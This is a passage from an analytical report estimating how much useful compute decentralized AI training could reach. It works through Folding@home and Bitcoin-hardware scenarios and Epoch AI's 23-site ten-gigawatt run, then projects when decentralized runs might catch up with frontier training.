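| Quality-adjusted compute | 35-billion-parameter model, χ 0.61 | 8.8 × 10²³ |

Utilization is lower than in the example because each node has to download 306 updates per round. About 4% of the original total remains. The local-equivalent figure is about a fifteenth of the total that Epoch AI compares with GPT-4's training.

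Folding@home's actual machines would have done worse. Kryś and colleagues count about 280,000 graphics cards at the peak, which supplied around 94% of the network's speed. A card with 8 GB of memory can hold a full replica of a model with at most half a billion parameters. According to the Chinchilla law, a model that small could not be better than one that a cluster trains with about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, however much text it was trained on.

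The cards would therefore have to share replicas, as Agora's did. With 140 cards per replica, they could hold 2,000 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. At their native speed, and using the three-day count of active devices, the cards would deliver 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 100 days. That speed is a low estimate, so it needs no deduction for MFU. Applying the example's utilization and node-days, which are generous for home computers, leaves 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The penalties for inner steps, compression and 2,000 replicas reduce this to between 4.6 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, before any loss from compressing activations. That is about as much as the 100 servers in the running example deliver.

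### Hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's

Epoch AI's larger scenario is based on the cost of Bitcoin mining equipment. One mining company reported a cost of $30 million for each exahash per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses at the number that completes a block). At that rate, the equipment for the whole Bitcoin network, which ran at about 943 exahashes per second, is worth about $30 billion. Mining chips can't train language models, but the same sum would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

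This figure is measured differently from the Folding@home one. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre delivers 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 30% MFU in 8-bit training, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. The Bitcoin scenario therefore appears to be nominal compute, with utilization already included, while the Folding@home total is closer to rated compute. The two totals as stated differ by a factor of 150, but the gap in nominal compute is a factor of more than 500 if the Folding@home scenario uses the 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the table.

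The useful share of the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI's figures for a larger project imply about 370,000 chips per gigawatt, which would form 46,000 nodes of eight chips each. Nodes in such a network couldn't all download every update, but suppose another method kept utilization at 91%. With 85% of node-days and the usual deduction for inner steps and compression, 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP remains. Dividing this by 8, under Epoch AI's replica rule, or by 12.5, under the joint law, leaves between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This result is little more than a guess because the network has so many replicas.

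### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

The same money spent on a few large sites would avoid most of these losses. Epoch AI has also outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips with a combined peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. At an MFU of 30%, they would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

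The sites would exchange gradients after every batch instead of training separately for hundreds of steps. Epoch AI calculates whether this is possible as follows:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. A batch can contain about 1.1 billion tokens before larger batches stop helping much, so the run takes 1.8 million steps.
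3. To finish in 100 days, each step must take no more than about 4.8 seconds.
4. With 16-bit gradients and links of 6 petabits per second, an exchange takes about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel around the 4,800-kilometre network.

The exchange adds less than 5% to the time each step takes, and at most five days in total, even if none of it overlaps with computing. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

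The sites average their gradients at every step, so they count as a single replica. This keeps η near 1, and almost all of the nominal compute is local-equivalent compute. If the sites used DiLoCo instead, the penalty for 23 replicas would be 2.1 under the joint law, far below the penalty for 46,000 replicas.

The 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that engineers have already solved the coordination of chips within each site, but its separate analysis estimates that conventional clusters start losing efficiency in a smaller run, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also extrapolated the batch size. If the largest useful batch were half as large, the run would take twice as many steps, and the exchange would lengthen each step by twice as large a percentage.

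A smaller test by NVIDIA supports the part about distance. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart at more than 96% of single-site speed, using about 3,000 chips in each set-up. Google DeepMind (2026) considers ordinary data parallelism impractical at global scale because of communication delays, so Epoch AI's plan depends on dedicated fibre within one region.

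### When decentralized runs might catch up

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20× a year. It estimated that frontier training compute grew about 5× a year, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. At these rates the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculated that decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. This implies that frontier runs start with about 2,000 times as much compute. If frontier compute grew 4× or 6× a year instead, catching up would take 4.7 or 6.3 years.

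The comparison uses nominal compute, with no deduction for η. Epoch AI says decentralized models would still be at a disadvantage after matching the frontier in size, but the five and a half years don't include the time needed to overcome that disadvantage. Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes would add 1.3 years.

The delay could be much longer if growth comes mainly from adding nodes. Under the joint law, 20 times as many nodes provide only about 10 times as much local-equivalent compute. If all future growth came from adding nodes, closing the gap would take about 11 years. This is a pessimistic case, because networks can also grow through faster nodes and longer runs, which don't add replicas.

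Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough hardware. It estimates from the Folding@home and Bitcoin scenarios that the largest networks could expand by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. It concludes that decentralized runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The factor of 30 implies that the largest network ran at about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is close to Templar's corrected speed and far below the speed in Epoch AI's article.

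Recent runs have grown more slowly than the trend of 20× a year. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues call the largest run of its kind, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and finished a little under 15 months later. That is growth of about 5.5× a year, barely faster than that of frontier training runs. Pluralis-8B, a few months later, used only a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. If compute had grown 20× a year from INTELLECT-1, the largest run would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2026.

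Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and a single large project could reverse it. The trillion-parameter model planned for Covenant-72B's network would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it is dense and trains on 20 tokens per parameter. At the speed the network achieved for Covenant-72B, training would take almost 60 years, so the network would need to be more than 200 times faster to finish within 100 days.
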